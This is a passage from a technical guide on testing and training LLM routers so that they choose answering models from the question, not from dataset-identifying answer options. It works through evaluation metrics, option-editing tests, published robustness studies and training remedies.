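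Another measure is how much the answering model's accuracy falls without the options. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Not all of this drop is due to cues in the options, because producing an answer is harder than choosing one even from options that contain no cues. The larger model from each provider led the smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and by 13.4 without them. A router trained only on multiple-choice records may therefore underestimate how much a larger model helps when users ask the same questions in free text.

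A developer could apply Cho and colleagues' calculation to a router by comparing its scores, with and without the question, for the two answering models it ranks highest. However, the router has always received a question before. Elazar and colleagues warn that a trained model's behaviour on an input with a part removed is ambiguous, since it may reflect the unfamiliar format instead of reliance on the part that remains. Training an options-only selector from scratch avoids that problem, but it tests a different selector from the one in use.

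## Testing a selector that is already trained

Customers can't retrain a commercial router, and retraining one's own selector takes many runs. Three tests need no retraining, only the trained selector and the recorded results of the answering models. They are described here in order of increasing effort. The first compares the selector with a table that assigns one model to each dataset. The second measures how strongly the selector's choices correlate with the dataset each query comes from. The third sends the selector edited prompts and counts how many choices change.

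### A table with one model per dataset

This table, which served as a baseline for the options-only selector, sends every query from a dataset to the model that did best on that dataset in training. If a selector scores no better than the table, there is no evidence that it does more than recognise datasets. Unlike the dataset oracle, the table doesn't use test results to pick its models, so the comparison is fair.

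The table also has to beat the best single model. If the same model is best on every dataset, the table always picks that model, and the comparison can't show whether the selector recognises datasets.

Each of Lee's task types came from a single source, so the table by task type shows how much a table by dataset can gain. The test had 98 questions, each in Korean, English and Hindi, for a total of 294. Claude Opus 5, the best single model, answered 245 correctly in both runs, compared with 266 for the table and 274 for the oracle. The table therefore gained 21 out of a possible 29, as described earlier. Choosing a model for each combination of task type and language gained two more. Of the eight questions that the oracle got right and the task-type table missed, seven were about coding.

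The figure of 21 is somewhat inflated, because Lee chose the models and scored them on the same questions. A fair test would choose the models on one half of the questions and score them on the other, keeping all three translations of a question in the same half. But that would leave only seven distinct questions per task type for choosing among 14 models, which is too few.

Wang and colleagues did use separate data, choosing one model per source on their training queries and scoring the choices on 800 others. They compared this table of choices with a random mix, which sends a fixed share of queries, chosen at random, to the more expensive of two models. The table beat the random mix at the two lowest budgets, but only when each answer was counted at its actual cost. When they charged every answer at its model's average cost, the table tied or lost. They conclude that much of its apparent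 advantage came from using expensive models where answers are short. On SPROUT, an older collection, a table by source beat even a router that was given the exact difficulty of each query. A table's value therefore depends on how much the models specialise.

A random mix of models is also a good baseline for any selector meant to save money, because the developer can adjust the share of questions each model gets until the mix costs the same as the selector. Wang and colleagues compared their 14 commercial settings with a cost-matched mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. All 14 were less accurate than the mix, by 1.0 to 10.5 points. The gap was within the margin of error only for vLLM's router.

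### Rerun noise

A selector's small lead over the table may disappear when the answering models run again. Lee's two runs used the same random seed and temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's answers, but 221 of the 4,116 correctness results (5.37%) changed. Of these, 115 went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 in 294 questions. Coding accounted for 73 of the changes and mathematics for one. With only two runs, the overall rate is a rough estimate.

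When the selector and the table choose the same model, they get the same recorded answer, so only queries where they choose different models affect the difference between their scores. Suppose they differ on 40 of 200 test queries, which gives 80 recorded results, two per query. If each result has a 5.37% chance of changing, independently of the others, a rerun would typically move the difference by about two queries, since √(80 × 0.0537) ≈ 2.1. That is about one percentage point, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that either is better.

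### How much the source explains

A selector can match the table's accuracy while making different choices, so the choices need a separate test. For commercial routers, Wang and colleagues used adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much knowing the source reduces uncertainty about a router's choice. AMI ranges from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match.

Take the router from the earlier worked example that follows the question and picks the wrong model a tenth of the time. With 100 queries from each dataset, it makes these choices:

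| Source | Sent to model 1 | Sent to model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 90 |

Entropy, H, measures the uncertainty about the choice in bits. If p is the share of queries that a model receives, then

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Over all 200 queries, each model receives half, so the entropy H is 1 bit. Within either dataset, the shares are 90% and 10%, so the entropy is 0.469 bits. Knowing the dataset therefore removes 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of uncertainty, which is the mutual information I.

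Random choices would also produce a little mutual information, because they rarely split perfectly evenly. Let E(I) be the average mutual information after shuffling the choices among all the queries, which is about 0.004 here. Then

AMI = (I − E(I)) / (H − E(I)) = (0.531 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.004) = 0.53

The correction for chance matters most when a router uses many models, because a model that receives only three queries can't receive them from every source. The commercial router Orca spread its queries over 96 models, and its AMI was −0.01.

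The router in the example never uses the options, yet six of the 14 commercial settings had a lower AMI. Its choices vary by dataset because most questions within a dataset suit the same model. A router would have an AMI of 1 whether it followed the options or recognised each dataset perfectly from the wording of its questions.

Some association with the source is also legitimate, because some datasets are harder than others. Wang and colleagues calculated the AMI of an ideal router that always sends the hardest queries to the more expensive of two models. The AMI ranged from 0.19 to 0.31, depending on the budget. The association can also be part of the design. vLLM's router, which had the highest AMI at 0.79, sorts queries into categories that the user defines and picks the most accurate model for each. The researchers had given it the eight task categories in their data.

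### Choices within a source

If a selector relies only on the source, its choices should not depend on differences between queries from the same source. Wang and colleagues checked whether commercial routers send harder queries to stronger models. They defined a query's difficulty as the share of 26 models that failed it, and ranked the models by their scores on a public index.

Their measure, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, compares pairs of queries that differ in difficulty and that the router sent to models of different strength. Let C be the number of pairs in which the harder query went to the stronger model, and D the number in which it went to the weaker one:

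gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

If 60 pairs are in the right order and 40 are in the wrong order, gamma is 0.20. The average gamma within sources ranged from −0.12 to 0.21 over the 14 settings, and zero was within the margin of error for nearly all of them.

The researchers also built their own router, which predicts difficulty and chooses between two models. On task categories absent from its training data, its AMI was 0.36 to 0.48, similar to that of several commercial routers, but its gamma within sources was 0.29 to 0.53. A router with a high AMI can therefore still distinguish between queries from the same source, so a test should use both measures.

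Gamma only works if the models have a clear order from weak to strong. It would miss a selector that sends geometry to one specialist and algebra to another. For such selectors, the developer can shuffle the choices among the queries within each dataset and recalculate the accuracy from the recorded results. In the worked example, the shuffled choices would average 80.5%, the same as the router, because we assumed that its mistakes were unrelated to which queries the models get right. Its choices within each dataset are therefore no better than chance. A router that sent the same share of each dataset's queries to each model but had an accuracy of 84% would have some skill at matching individual queries to models.

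A simpler check is to send the selector easy queries from a category that is usually hard. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, did this with routers that choose between a weaker and a stronger model. They used coding, arithmetic and translation tasks that they considered simple enough for the weaker model to do equally well. Three of the routers were open ones trained on preferences between chatbot answers. The other two were commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, one for Meta's models and one for Anthropic's. The table gives the share of queries that each router sent to the stronger model, with ordinary writing tasks for comparison:

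| Router | Simple code (%) | Easy LeetCode problems (%) | Simple arithmetic (%) | Translation (%) | Writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, matrix factorization | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Open, BERT | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93.8 | 45 |
| Open, language model | 92 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 55 |
| Bedrock, Meta | 32 | 24 | 70 | 65.3 | 75 |
| Bedrock, Anthropic | 30 | 7 | 64 | 79.5 | 70 |

The open routers sent nearly all the simple code, arithmetic and translation to the stronger model, which is good evidence that they respond to category rather than difficulty. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the commercial routers have the same limitation. That conclusion seems too strong, because both commercial routers sent most of the simple code to the weaker model.

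The open routers score each query and send it to the stronger model if the score is above a threshold, so the percentage sent there depends on the threshold the developer chooses. On the mathematics questions of MT-Bench, a set of chatbot tasks, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 lowered this percentage from 100% to 0%. The router must have scored all these questions between 0.6 and 0.8, which suggests that it hardly distinguished between them.

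### Routers that mostly pick the strongest model

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu and colleagues argue instead that routers mainly learn which models are best overall. They compared how often routers chose each model on all queries and on hard ones, which at most three of nine models answered correctly. Each model's share barely changed. The routers still strongly favoured the models with the best overall averages, even though correct answers to hard queries were spread much more evenly across all nine.

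If a selector picks the same model for almost every question, its choices depend little on the source or the options. Editing the options would change few of those choices, but that wouldn't mean that the selector uses the question instead. The developer should therefore check how often the selector picks the model it chooses most before running the other tests.

The two accounts are compatible, since both describe routers that largely ignore differences between individual queries. The patterns may differ because the routers were designed for different goals. Lu and colleagues analysed routers designed only for accuracy, which favours the strongest model. Most commercial routers also have to save money, so they send some queries to cheaper models, and a query's source is an easy way to choose those queries.

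Lu and colleagues also compared pairs of good routers. On one benchmark, some pairs chose different models for up to 70% of the queries, yet the typical gap in accuracy on each benchmark was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. When two routers disagreed, one model was right and the other wrong in only about 10% to 23% of cases, and these wins and losses mostly cancelled out. Counting changed choices therefore measures how sensitive a selector is to the change, but gives little information about how much accuracy it loses.

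### Editing the options

A router that follows the source may not be using the options. The code and arithmetic problems that Kassem and colleagues used had no answer options, and neither did most of the tasks in Wang and colleagues' data, such as fixing bugs and editing spreadsheets. An options-only classifier can't show whether the router uses the options, so the developer has to change the options and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

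Only the selector receives the edited prompt. The answering model still gets the original options, so its recorded results stay valid and the best model for each query stays the same. A commercial router may pass the edited prompt to the model it picks, but the developer can record the model's name and discard the answer. Wang and colleagues recorded the routers' choices and generated the answers separately.

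There are three useful edits:

- Reordering the options keeps every word and the length of the list. It shows whether the selector relies on their order. A selector that recognises a dataset by the words in its options will pass this test.
- Paraphrasing the options, for example changing "car" to "automobile", shows whether the selector relies on the exact words. It may still recognise the dataset from their meaning, since a paraphrased list of animals is still a list of animals.
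- Swapping in another dataset's options is the most direct test. If the selector relies on the options to recognise the dataset, it should switch to the model that it usually picks for the other dataset.

Suppose a selector chooses among three models. It usually picks model 1 for datasets A and C and model 2 for dataset B. The developer takes 100 queries from A that the selector sent to model 1, and sends each one again in five versions:

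| Version of the prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Options reordered | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Options paraphrased | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| Options from C | 84 | 8 | 8 |
| Options from B | 30 | 62 | 8 |

When A's questions are paired with B's options, 70 choices change, but some may change only because the prompt is odd. C's options are equally foreign to A's questions, and they change 16 choices. The better measure is the number of queries that move to B's usual model, which is 62 with B's options and 8 with C's. The difference of 54 suggests that the options decide the choice for about half of the queries tested.

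If model 2 is 20 points less accurate than model 1 on A, as in the earlier example, moving 54 more queries in every 100 to it would lower accuracy by about 11 points (0.54 × 20). The developer can calculate the exact loss from the recorded results.

The test works because it creates examples that the training data lacked, in which the question calls for one model and the options call for another. One pair of datasets may be unusual, so the developer should repeat the swap in the other direction and with several pairs.

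Rerunning the unchanged prompts shows how much the selector's choices vary when the prompt stays the same. Lee's 5.37% can't be used for this because it describes the correctness of the answering models, not the choices of a router. Some commercial routers also change over time. OpenRouter's router picks the models that its users chose most often for similar tasks in the past seven days, and Orca's router keeps learning from the queries it receives. The developer should therefore send all the versions close together in time and in mixed order. Otherwise, a change in the router could be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

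### How unnatural edits can mislead

In a test similar to swapping the options, Kassem and colleagues added mathematics or coding keywords to writing, science and role-play queries that a router had sent to the weaker model. On average, 98% of the choices switched to the stronger model. The result shows that a few words can outweigh the rest of a prompt, but it doesn't show that switching was a mistake. A request for a story that also mentions Python functions might be harder, and nothing in the prompt marked the extra words as irrelevant. Adding the same number of neutral words to other copies of the queries would have been a useful control.

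Swapping options can also produce a prompt unlike anything in the training data, such as a question about which enzyme cuts a piece of DNA followed by a list of ten animals. The selector's choice may then be arbitrary. Swaps work best between datasets whose options suit each other's questions but whose best models differ. CIFAR-100 and OOD-CV, from the 2024 image experiment, are such a pair, though the developer should use only ten of CIFAR-100's classes to match the length of OOD-CV's list.

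Some selectors change many of their choices after any edit. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) tests routers on queries edited in five ways: typos, synonyms, changed syntax, full paraphrase and added irrelevant text. One router, a language model that chose from descriptions of the answering models, kept its original choice for only 59% to 62% of RouterBench queries, whatever the type of edit. If about 40% of a selector's choices change after a typo, the same rate of change after swapping the options is no evidence of a shortcut.

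Huot and colleagues infer that the routers' decisions don't depend on surface features, because typos did as much harm as paraphrases. But the routers may also have rated several models about equally, so that any small change could alter their choice.

Stable choices can also be misleading, because a router that always picks the same model gets a perfect score for stability, as Huot and colleagues point out. In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured stability under paraphrases, grammatical changes, synonyms and typos. RouteLLM ranked first of eleven routers on this measure, but tenth on how close it came to the best accuracy possible with its models.

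These studies treat a changed choice as a fault because they assume that rewording a query doesn't change which model is best for it. That assumption may be wrong if the answering model also gets the new wording. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) notes that language models can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so the best model may depend partly on the wording. The option edits avoid this problem because the answering model still gets the original prompt. But a developer who wants to know how well a router serves users with different writing styles has to run the answering models on the new wording as well.

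General robustness tests can also fail to check whether a selector relies on the answer options. *Routing Without Embeddings* used a language model to rewrite its test queries, but told the model to preserve every answer option. A router that relied on the options could easily pass this test. The paper also tested mechanically corrupted queries. Even with 30% of the characters corrupted, its pattern-based router lost only 1.43 points of accuracy, and the routers that used sentence embeddings lost 0.96 to 1.16 points. A small loss of accuracy after an edit is weak evidence that a selector ignores the edited text, so the developer should also count how often the selector's choice changes.

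## Choosing what the selector should see of the options

The tests so far compare a selector that receives every answer option with one that receives none. A developer can also choose something in between, such as including in the input that a question is multiple choice but leaving out the options. This may work better than withholding everything about the options, because they contain useful information as well as clues to the dataset.

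### One query in seven versions

Take the question "Which enzyme cuts DNA at the sequence GAATTC?" with four options. The answering model always receives all four. The selector's copy begins with the question and continues in one of seven ways:

| Version | What follows the question in the selector's copy |
|---|---|
| No options | Nothing |
| Format tag | Answer format: multiple choice |
| Number of options | Answer format: multiple choice, 4 options |
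| Placeholders | A. word B. word C. word D. word |
| Random dropping | In training, the full list for some queries and nothing for the others |
| Random replacement | In training, the full list for some queries and another query's list for the others, such as A. car B. sofa C. train D. bicycle |
| Full list | A. EcoRI B. BamHI C. HindIII D. NotI |

Each version is a candidate for use and also a control for the others. The format tag shows how much the selector gains from knowing that the question is multiple choice, and the next version shows how much it gains from also knowing the number of options. If each placeholder repeats "word" as many times as the real option has words, the placeholders are as long as the full list, so any difference in results between the two is due to the wording of the options.

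Suppose the scores on held-out datasets are 66% with no options, 68% with the format tag, 68% with the number of options, 67% with placeholders and 63% with the full list. Then the format helps by two points, the number of options adds nothing, the length or layout lowers the score by one point, and the wording lowers it by four more. To find out whether the four-point drop comes from a shortcut, the developer needs to run the same comparison in distribution, as in the retraining test.

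Even a short version of the options can reveal the dataset. Among the ten image datasets of Cooper and colleagues, only CIFAR-100 has 100 options, while at least five datasets have two. Reporting the number in broad groups, such as "two", "three to five" and "more than five", would put CIFAR-100 in the same group as OOD-CV. The format tag reveals the least, and placeholders reveal more than the number because they also show the lengths of the options, which can be typical of a dataset.

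Some questions make little sense without their options. A selector that sees only "Which of the following statements is correct?" can't tell whether the question is about biology or law. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study of training language models on multiple-choice questions, used a filter to find questions that depend on their options. The signs include phrases such as "which of the following" or "except", and questions that ask for the best of several descriptions.

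A developer could show the list only for these questions. But if one dataset phrases most of its questions this way, the presence of a list would become a clue to the dataset. A short topic label may be safer. A separate model could write the label after reading the full prompt, similar to how SeLMRoute uses a separate model to answer sixteen fixed questions about each query.

### Why the answer format may be worth keeping

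The best evidence for keeping some information about the options comes from Torti and colleagues. Their simplest router copies from the 100 training queries most similar to the new query. Nearly all of these neighbours came from the new query's own dataset (95.5% on RouterBench and 97.3% on SPROUT, a collection of six datasets), and without that dataset the router did no better than the best single model.

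When the router had to rely on other datasets, the one that supplied the most neighbours was usually not the best guide to how the models compared on the held-out dataset. Torti and colleagues checked this for each held-out dataset at thirteen cost settings. On RouterBench, the main source of neighbours was the best guide in 7 of 91 cases, whereas picking one of the other six datasets at random would give about 15. On SPROUT, it was the best guide in 21 of 78 cases, compared with about 16 for random picks.

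The cost settings are values of λ in the researchers' measure of a router's usefulness:

utility = correctness − λ × cost in dollars

At λ = 100, spending an extra tenth of a cent on a query lowers the utility as much as losing ten percentage points of accuracy. The researchers average the utility over thirteen values of λ, from 0 to 500.

As described earlier, replacing the embedding with the internal state of a language model that had just read the prompt improved the router. An embedding model learns to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers, while this language model learned to respond to instructions, so its state may reflect the kind of answer that should come next. On RouterBench, 99.9% of the neighbours found with the internal state had the same answer format as the query, compared with 76.4% of those found with the embedding. On SPROUT, the share rose from 58.9% to 90.2%.

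To find out how much the format matters, Torti and colleagues went back to the ordinary embedding and let the router copy only from queries with the same answer format. The table gives the average utility on held-out datasets:

| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Ordinary embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Ordinary embedding, same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
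| Internal state of a language model | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

The restriction achieves 92% of the internal state's improvement on RouterBench but only 27% on SPROUT. Torti and colleagues caution that it also changes which datasets supply the neighbours, so the gain may not come from the format. When they hold out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the only other free-text datasets in RouterBench are MBPP (programming tasks) and MT-Bench. The restricted router has to copy from these two, which may be better guides for reasons other than their format.

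Most of the gain on RouterBench seems to come from better cost predictions. Using only the internal-state router's cost estimates raised utility from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while using only its correctness estimates raised it to 0.6754. With cost left out (λ = 0), restricting the format barely changed utility on RouterBench (0.7900 to 0.7902) and lowered it on SPROUT (0.8035 to 0.7972).

GSM8K accounts for nearly nine tenths of the improvement from using the internal state on RouterBench. With the ordinary embedding, most neighbours of GSM8K questions came from MMLU, which is multiple choice. Models probably write much longer answers to mathematics problems than to multiple-choice questions, so a router that estimates cost from MMLU neighbours would underestimate how much an expensive model costs on GSM8K. This explanation is a guess, because Torti and colleagues did not measure answer length.

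A format tag is therefore most promising for a router that has to save money and receives both multiple-choice and free-text queries. These results give little reason to add one to a router that only has to be accurate. Torti and colleagues used the format as a strict filter, whereas a router that receives the tag as a few extra words may ignore it.

The developer can also change how the router uses its training data. In a method that Torti and colleagues call Family Adaptation, a classifier estimates how much a query resembles each training dataset. If the estimate is 60% MMLU and 40% GSM8K, the router averages each model's results on the two datasets with those weights and picks the model with the highest average. With the ordinary embedding, Family Adaptation scored 0.7006 on RouterBench and 0.7603 on SPROUT, slightly higher than the format restriction on both, and it needed no format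 label.

### When the number of options matters

The number of options can be a legitimate reason to prefer one answering model over another. Guo and colleagues took 9,417 questions with ten options from MMLU-Pro and made versions with two, four, six and eight options by removing wrong answers at random. They trained copies of a language model on each version by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and tested every copy on every version. They also trained a copy on an equal mix of all five. The table gives some of the results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

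| Trained on | Tested on 2 options (%) | 4 options (%) | 6 options (%) | 8 options (%) | 10 options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 80.3 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| 10 options | 77.0 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| A mix of all five | 80.0 | 70.2 | 62.9 | 59.5 | 57.6 |

The copy trained on ten options was better on all questions except those with two options, where the copy trained on two was better. Llama always did best when tested with the same number of options it was trained on. Qwen2-7B, the other model, followed this pattern less strictly. Part of the reason may be a bias toward certain letters. After training on two options, both models chose A and B too often on questions with ten.

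Suppose a router has to choose between the first two copies, and half of the queries have two options and half have ten. Always using the copy trained on ten options gives an average of 67.8%, while choosing by the number of options gives 69.4%. This rule should also work on new datasets, because it depends on how the models behave and not on which dataset a question comes from. A router that isn't given the number of options would miss this 1.6-point gain.

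This is an extreme case, since few developers train a model only on questions with the same number of options. Also, Guo and colleagues trained answering models rather than selectors, so their results aren't evidence that a selector can use the number of options without treating it as a clue to the dataset.

Their mixed training is still a useful example for selectors. Averaged over the five tests, the mixed copy of Llama scored 66.0%, about the same as the best copy trained on a single number of options and 0.8 points above the average of those copies. For Qwen2-7B, the mixed copy was 0.4 points below the best and 0.1 above the average. Mixing is a reasonable choice when the developer doesn't know how many options future questions will have, but the gain is small.

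### Removing identity from the input

In a related experiment, *RAGCompass* (Six, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed a different kind of identity information from a selector's input. The selector chooses among five retrievers, which are search methods that find passages for a language model to read before it answers. It reads the passages from each retriever and decides which set the model should get. In one version, it also received an identity embedding for each retriever, a list of numbers learned in training that works like a name.

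The researchers removed each retriever from training in turn but kept it as a candidate in the test. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of the final answer match the correct answer:

| Retriever absent from training | Selector without identity | Selector with identity |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| BM25 | 0.349 | 0.338 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.349 | 0.329 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.348 | 0.271 |
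| HippoRAG2 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.322 |

With all five retrievers in training, the selector without identity scored 0.355. Six and colleagues also tried about twenty variations on its final stage, some of which used identity, and none scored above about 0.353 unless the rest of the selector was retrained. Including identity therefore did not clearly help with familiar retrievers, and it lowered the score by 2.7 points on average with a new one.

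The selector with identity barely compared passages when one of the retrievers was new. On queries where the new retriever was the right choice, this selector picked it 99.8% of the time if the new retriever was ColBERTv2, but 0.4% of the time if it was BM25. The selector without identity picked the new retriever 33.0% and 24.4% of the time, respectively. These figures cover only the 18.7% of queries on which the best two retrievers gave clearly different results, so the effect over all queries would be smaller.

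Hiding answer options may help less than hiding retriever identities. A new retriever's identity embedding is untrained, so its effect on the selector is arbitrary. A new list of options consists of words that a language model already knows, which gives the selector meaningful input. Identities also belong to the retrievers the selector chooses between, whereas answer options are part of the query.

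Six and colleagues' selector also did fairly well on new datasets. On the three datasets where it had a substantial advantage over the best single retriever, it kept 103%, 84% and 49% of that advantage when the dataset was left out of training. It could do this because it compares what the candidates found, which requires running all five retrievers on every query. A router could also compare the answers of all its models, but then it would save no money.

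Another approach is to change the embedding (the numbers that represent a prompt) so that it reflects the dataset less. Pichlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *What the Router Sees Matters*, used 70,000 prompts from seven datasets in several languages. Their router sorts prompts into eight groups and sends each group to its own fine-tuned version of a language model. With standard embeddings, the groups mostly followed language and format. The researchers then trained a small network to give each question an embedding similar to its correct answer's, so that questions with similar answers were close together.

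The new groups followed topic more and the source dataset less, but the accuracy of the whole system stayed about the same. When Torti and colleagues used a language model's internal state instead of the ordinary embedding on SPROUT, the average share of a query's neighbours that came from a single dataset rose from 84.1% to 92.0%, yet utility also rose. Both results suggest that how strongly a router groups queries by dataset matters less than whether it matches a new dataset to one where the same models do well.

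### Dropping and replacing options during training

Random dropping affects what a selector learns differently from random replacement, although the two methods look similar. When a developer drops the list from half of the training queries, the remaining lists still identify their datasets perfectly. The selector can learn to use the options when they are present and the question when they are not. The shortcut can then fail as before when the selector receives a list from a new dataset. Dropping therefore only helps if the developer also hides the options when the selector is in use. Its main advantage is that one trained selector can handle queries with and without options, which makes the two easy to compare.

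Replacement breaks the link between the options and the right choice. In the earlier worked example, the options always indicated the better model in training, and the question did so 90% of the time. Suppose the developer gives a share p of the training queries a list drawn at random from dataset A or B, and keeps the original labels. Half of these queries get a list from the wrong dataset, so the options now indicate the better model with probability

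1 − p/2

This falls below 90% when p is above 20%. An ideal learner would then follow the question whenever the two disagree, which makes it much more accurate on the new dataset and slightly less accurate on the familiar ones.

A real network may need many more replacements, because it tends to rely on the easier cue. When Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on reading questions, the share of counter-examples had to reach 80% or 90% before the model stopped depending on a shortcut. In our example, replacing 20% of the lists makes only 10% of the queries counter-examples.

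Nobody seems to have tested replacement on a router, but a similar method for models that answer questions gives some idea of its side effects. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied prompts with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the hint, much as replacement teaches a selector to make the same choice whichever list it receives.

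Gupta and colleagues trained two small language models with four versions of the method. All four versions made the models follow wrong hints less often, but they reduced the following of correct hints by about as much. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, the rate of following correct hints fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the rate of following wrong ones. In the eighth, training barely reduced how often the model followed wrong hints.

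They also tried to make one of the methods more selective by using training targets that accounted for whether the hint was right. This mostly weakened the whole effect.

The position of the hint also mattered. In training, every hint came before the question. When the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two of the methods reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. Training one method with hints in four positions made it work on hints at the end too, but on Llama this halved its effect on hints before the question.

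These results apply to replacing answer options only by analogy, since a hint is a suggestion from outside the question and the options are part of it. They still suggest that replacement will make a selector ignore useful information in the options along with the shortcut. This is almost certain if the replacement lists are completely random, because they contain nothing useful to learn.

The developer can limit the loss by choosing which features the replacement lists share with the originals. If the developer always replaces a list of four numbers with another list of four numbers, the selector can still learn from the format, the number of options and the fact that they are numbers. But each of these features can also help identify the dataset, so the developer should keep only those likely to be useful on other datasets.

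Given the finding about position, a selector that has learned to ignore option lists after the question may still follow a list before it. The developer should vary the layout and source of the lists in training, and keep some layouts and sources out of training for use in testing.

### Other changes to training

Replacement is a form of augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training examples. Developers can also collect more datasets or change how the selector learns from the ones they have. The table compares these remedies:

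| Remedy | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| More datasets | Results from every answering model on new queries | Each new dataset also has its own recognisable options |
| Augmentation | Replacement lists that leave the right choice unchanged | The selector ignores useful information or resists only familiar changes |
| Debiasing | A separate model that captures the shortcut | It finds no examples where the shortcut fails |
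| Group-robust training | Labelled groups, including some where the shortcut fails | The groups don't separate the shortcut from the task |

Collecting data is expensive because every answering model has to run on every query. Lu and colleagues expanded a training set from 23,000 queries to 300,000, with results for nine models on each, or 2.7 million in total. More queries from the same datasets would not break the link between options and models, and more datasets might not either if each has its own list of options. But adding datasets does make the shortcut harder to learn, because the selector has to learn which model is best for each list, while a rule based on the question can stay the same. The most useful additions are datasets whose options resemble those of an existing dataset but whose best model is different.

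Debiasing usually starts with a deliberately limited model, such as the options-only selector described earlier. The developer then gives the examples this model gets right less weight in training, so that the main selector learns mostly from the rest. In the worked example, the options-only selector picks the better model on every query from A and B, so no examples are left on which the main selector could learn to do better. Debiasing therefore needs some queries on which the options point to the wrong model. It can also discourage the selector from using options that are a good guide on new datasets, because the limited model gets those examples right too.

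Group-robust training divides the data into groups and tries to raise the score on the worst one. With datasets as the groups, which is the natural choice, it would still select the options rule in the worked example, because that rule scores 80% on its worst dataset and the question rule scores 78%.

The result changes if the developer adds queries with swapped options and treats them as separate groups. On questions from B with options from A, the options rule picks model 1 and scores 60%, while the question rule still scores 78%. Group-robust training now selects the question rule, even if the swapped groups are small, because it optimizes only the worst group's score. Plain augmentation has the same effect only if it replaces more than 20% of the option lists. With group-robust training, though, a selector can easily overfit a very small group.

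Special training methods can also look better than they are. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests on coloured digits, a method designed to ignore changing cues beat standard training only when the researchers chose its settings using the test data. A developer who tries one of these methods should compare it with hiding the options from the selector, which needs no extra data and has no settings to adjust.

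### Deciding which version to use

A developer can choose among the versions in six steps.

1. Estimate how many future queries will come from datasets used in training. In the worked example, following the options gains 2 points on familiar datasets and loses 18 on the new one. If all new datasets were like that one, showing the full list would pay off only if more than 90% of queries came from familiar datasets.
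2. Start with the version that has no options, and measure its accuracy and cost on held-out datasets.
3. If the queries include both multiple choice and free text, add a format tag, then the number of options in broad groups. Keep each addition only if it improves the results on most held-out datasets and by more than the usual variation between seeds.
4. If many questions make no sense without their options, try a topic label, then the full list with random replacement in training.
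5. Score the chosen version on datasets that played no part in choosing it. Suppose six versions are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The best-looking one will on average score about 0.9 points too high.
6. Compare the chosen version with the best single model. If the router is meant to save money, also compare it with a random mix of models that costs the same.

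If there are only a few datasets, the developer can carry out step 5 by leaving out each one in turn, choosing a version on the others, and scoring it on the one left out. This takes many training runs, so it may be better to compare only two or three versions. If two of them do about equally well, the one that reveals less about the options is safer.

In step 6, the developer should judge the best single model by the same balance of accuracy and cost as the router. If the router doesn't clearly beat it on held-out datasets, the single model is the better choice for new kinds of query. It is also the safer choice if the developer has too few datasets to tell.

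How often this happens depends on whether cost matters. When cost was ignored, none of Torti and colleagues' routers beat the best single model on held-out datasets, whichever embedding they used. Averaged over the cost settings, their best router scored 0.7157 against 0.6618 on RouterBench, and 0.7767 against 0.7575 on SPROUT. A developer who only wants accuracy should expect to use a single model for unfamiliar queries unless a test shows otherwise, while one who needs to save money has more to gain from a router.

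The developer can also combine the two by using the router for familiar queries and the best single model for the rest. This requires a way to recognise unfamiliar queries. Torti and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings, and it identified the right dataset for 99.97% of new queries from RouterBench's seven datasets. But such a classifier always picks one of the datasets it was trained on, even when a query comes from none of them. The developer could send a query to the single model whenever the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, and use held-out datasets to set that threshold. If the classifier is often confident about queries from the held-out datasets, its confidence can't be used to identify unfamiliar queries, and the single model should handle every query that might be unfamiliar.
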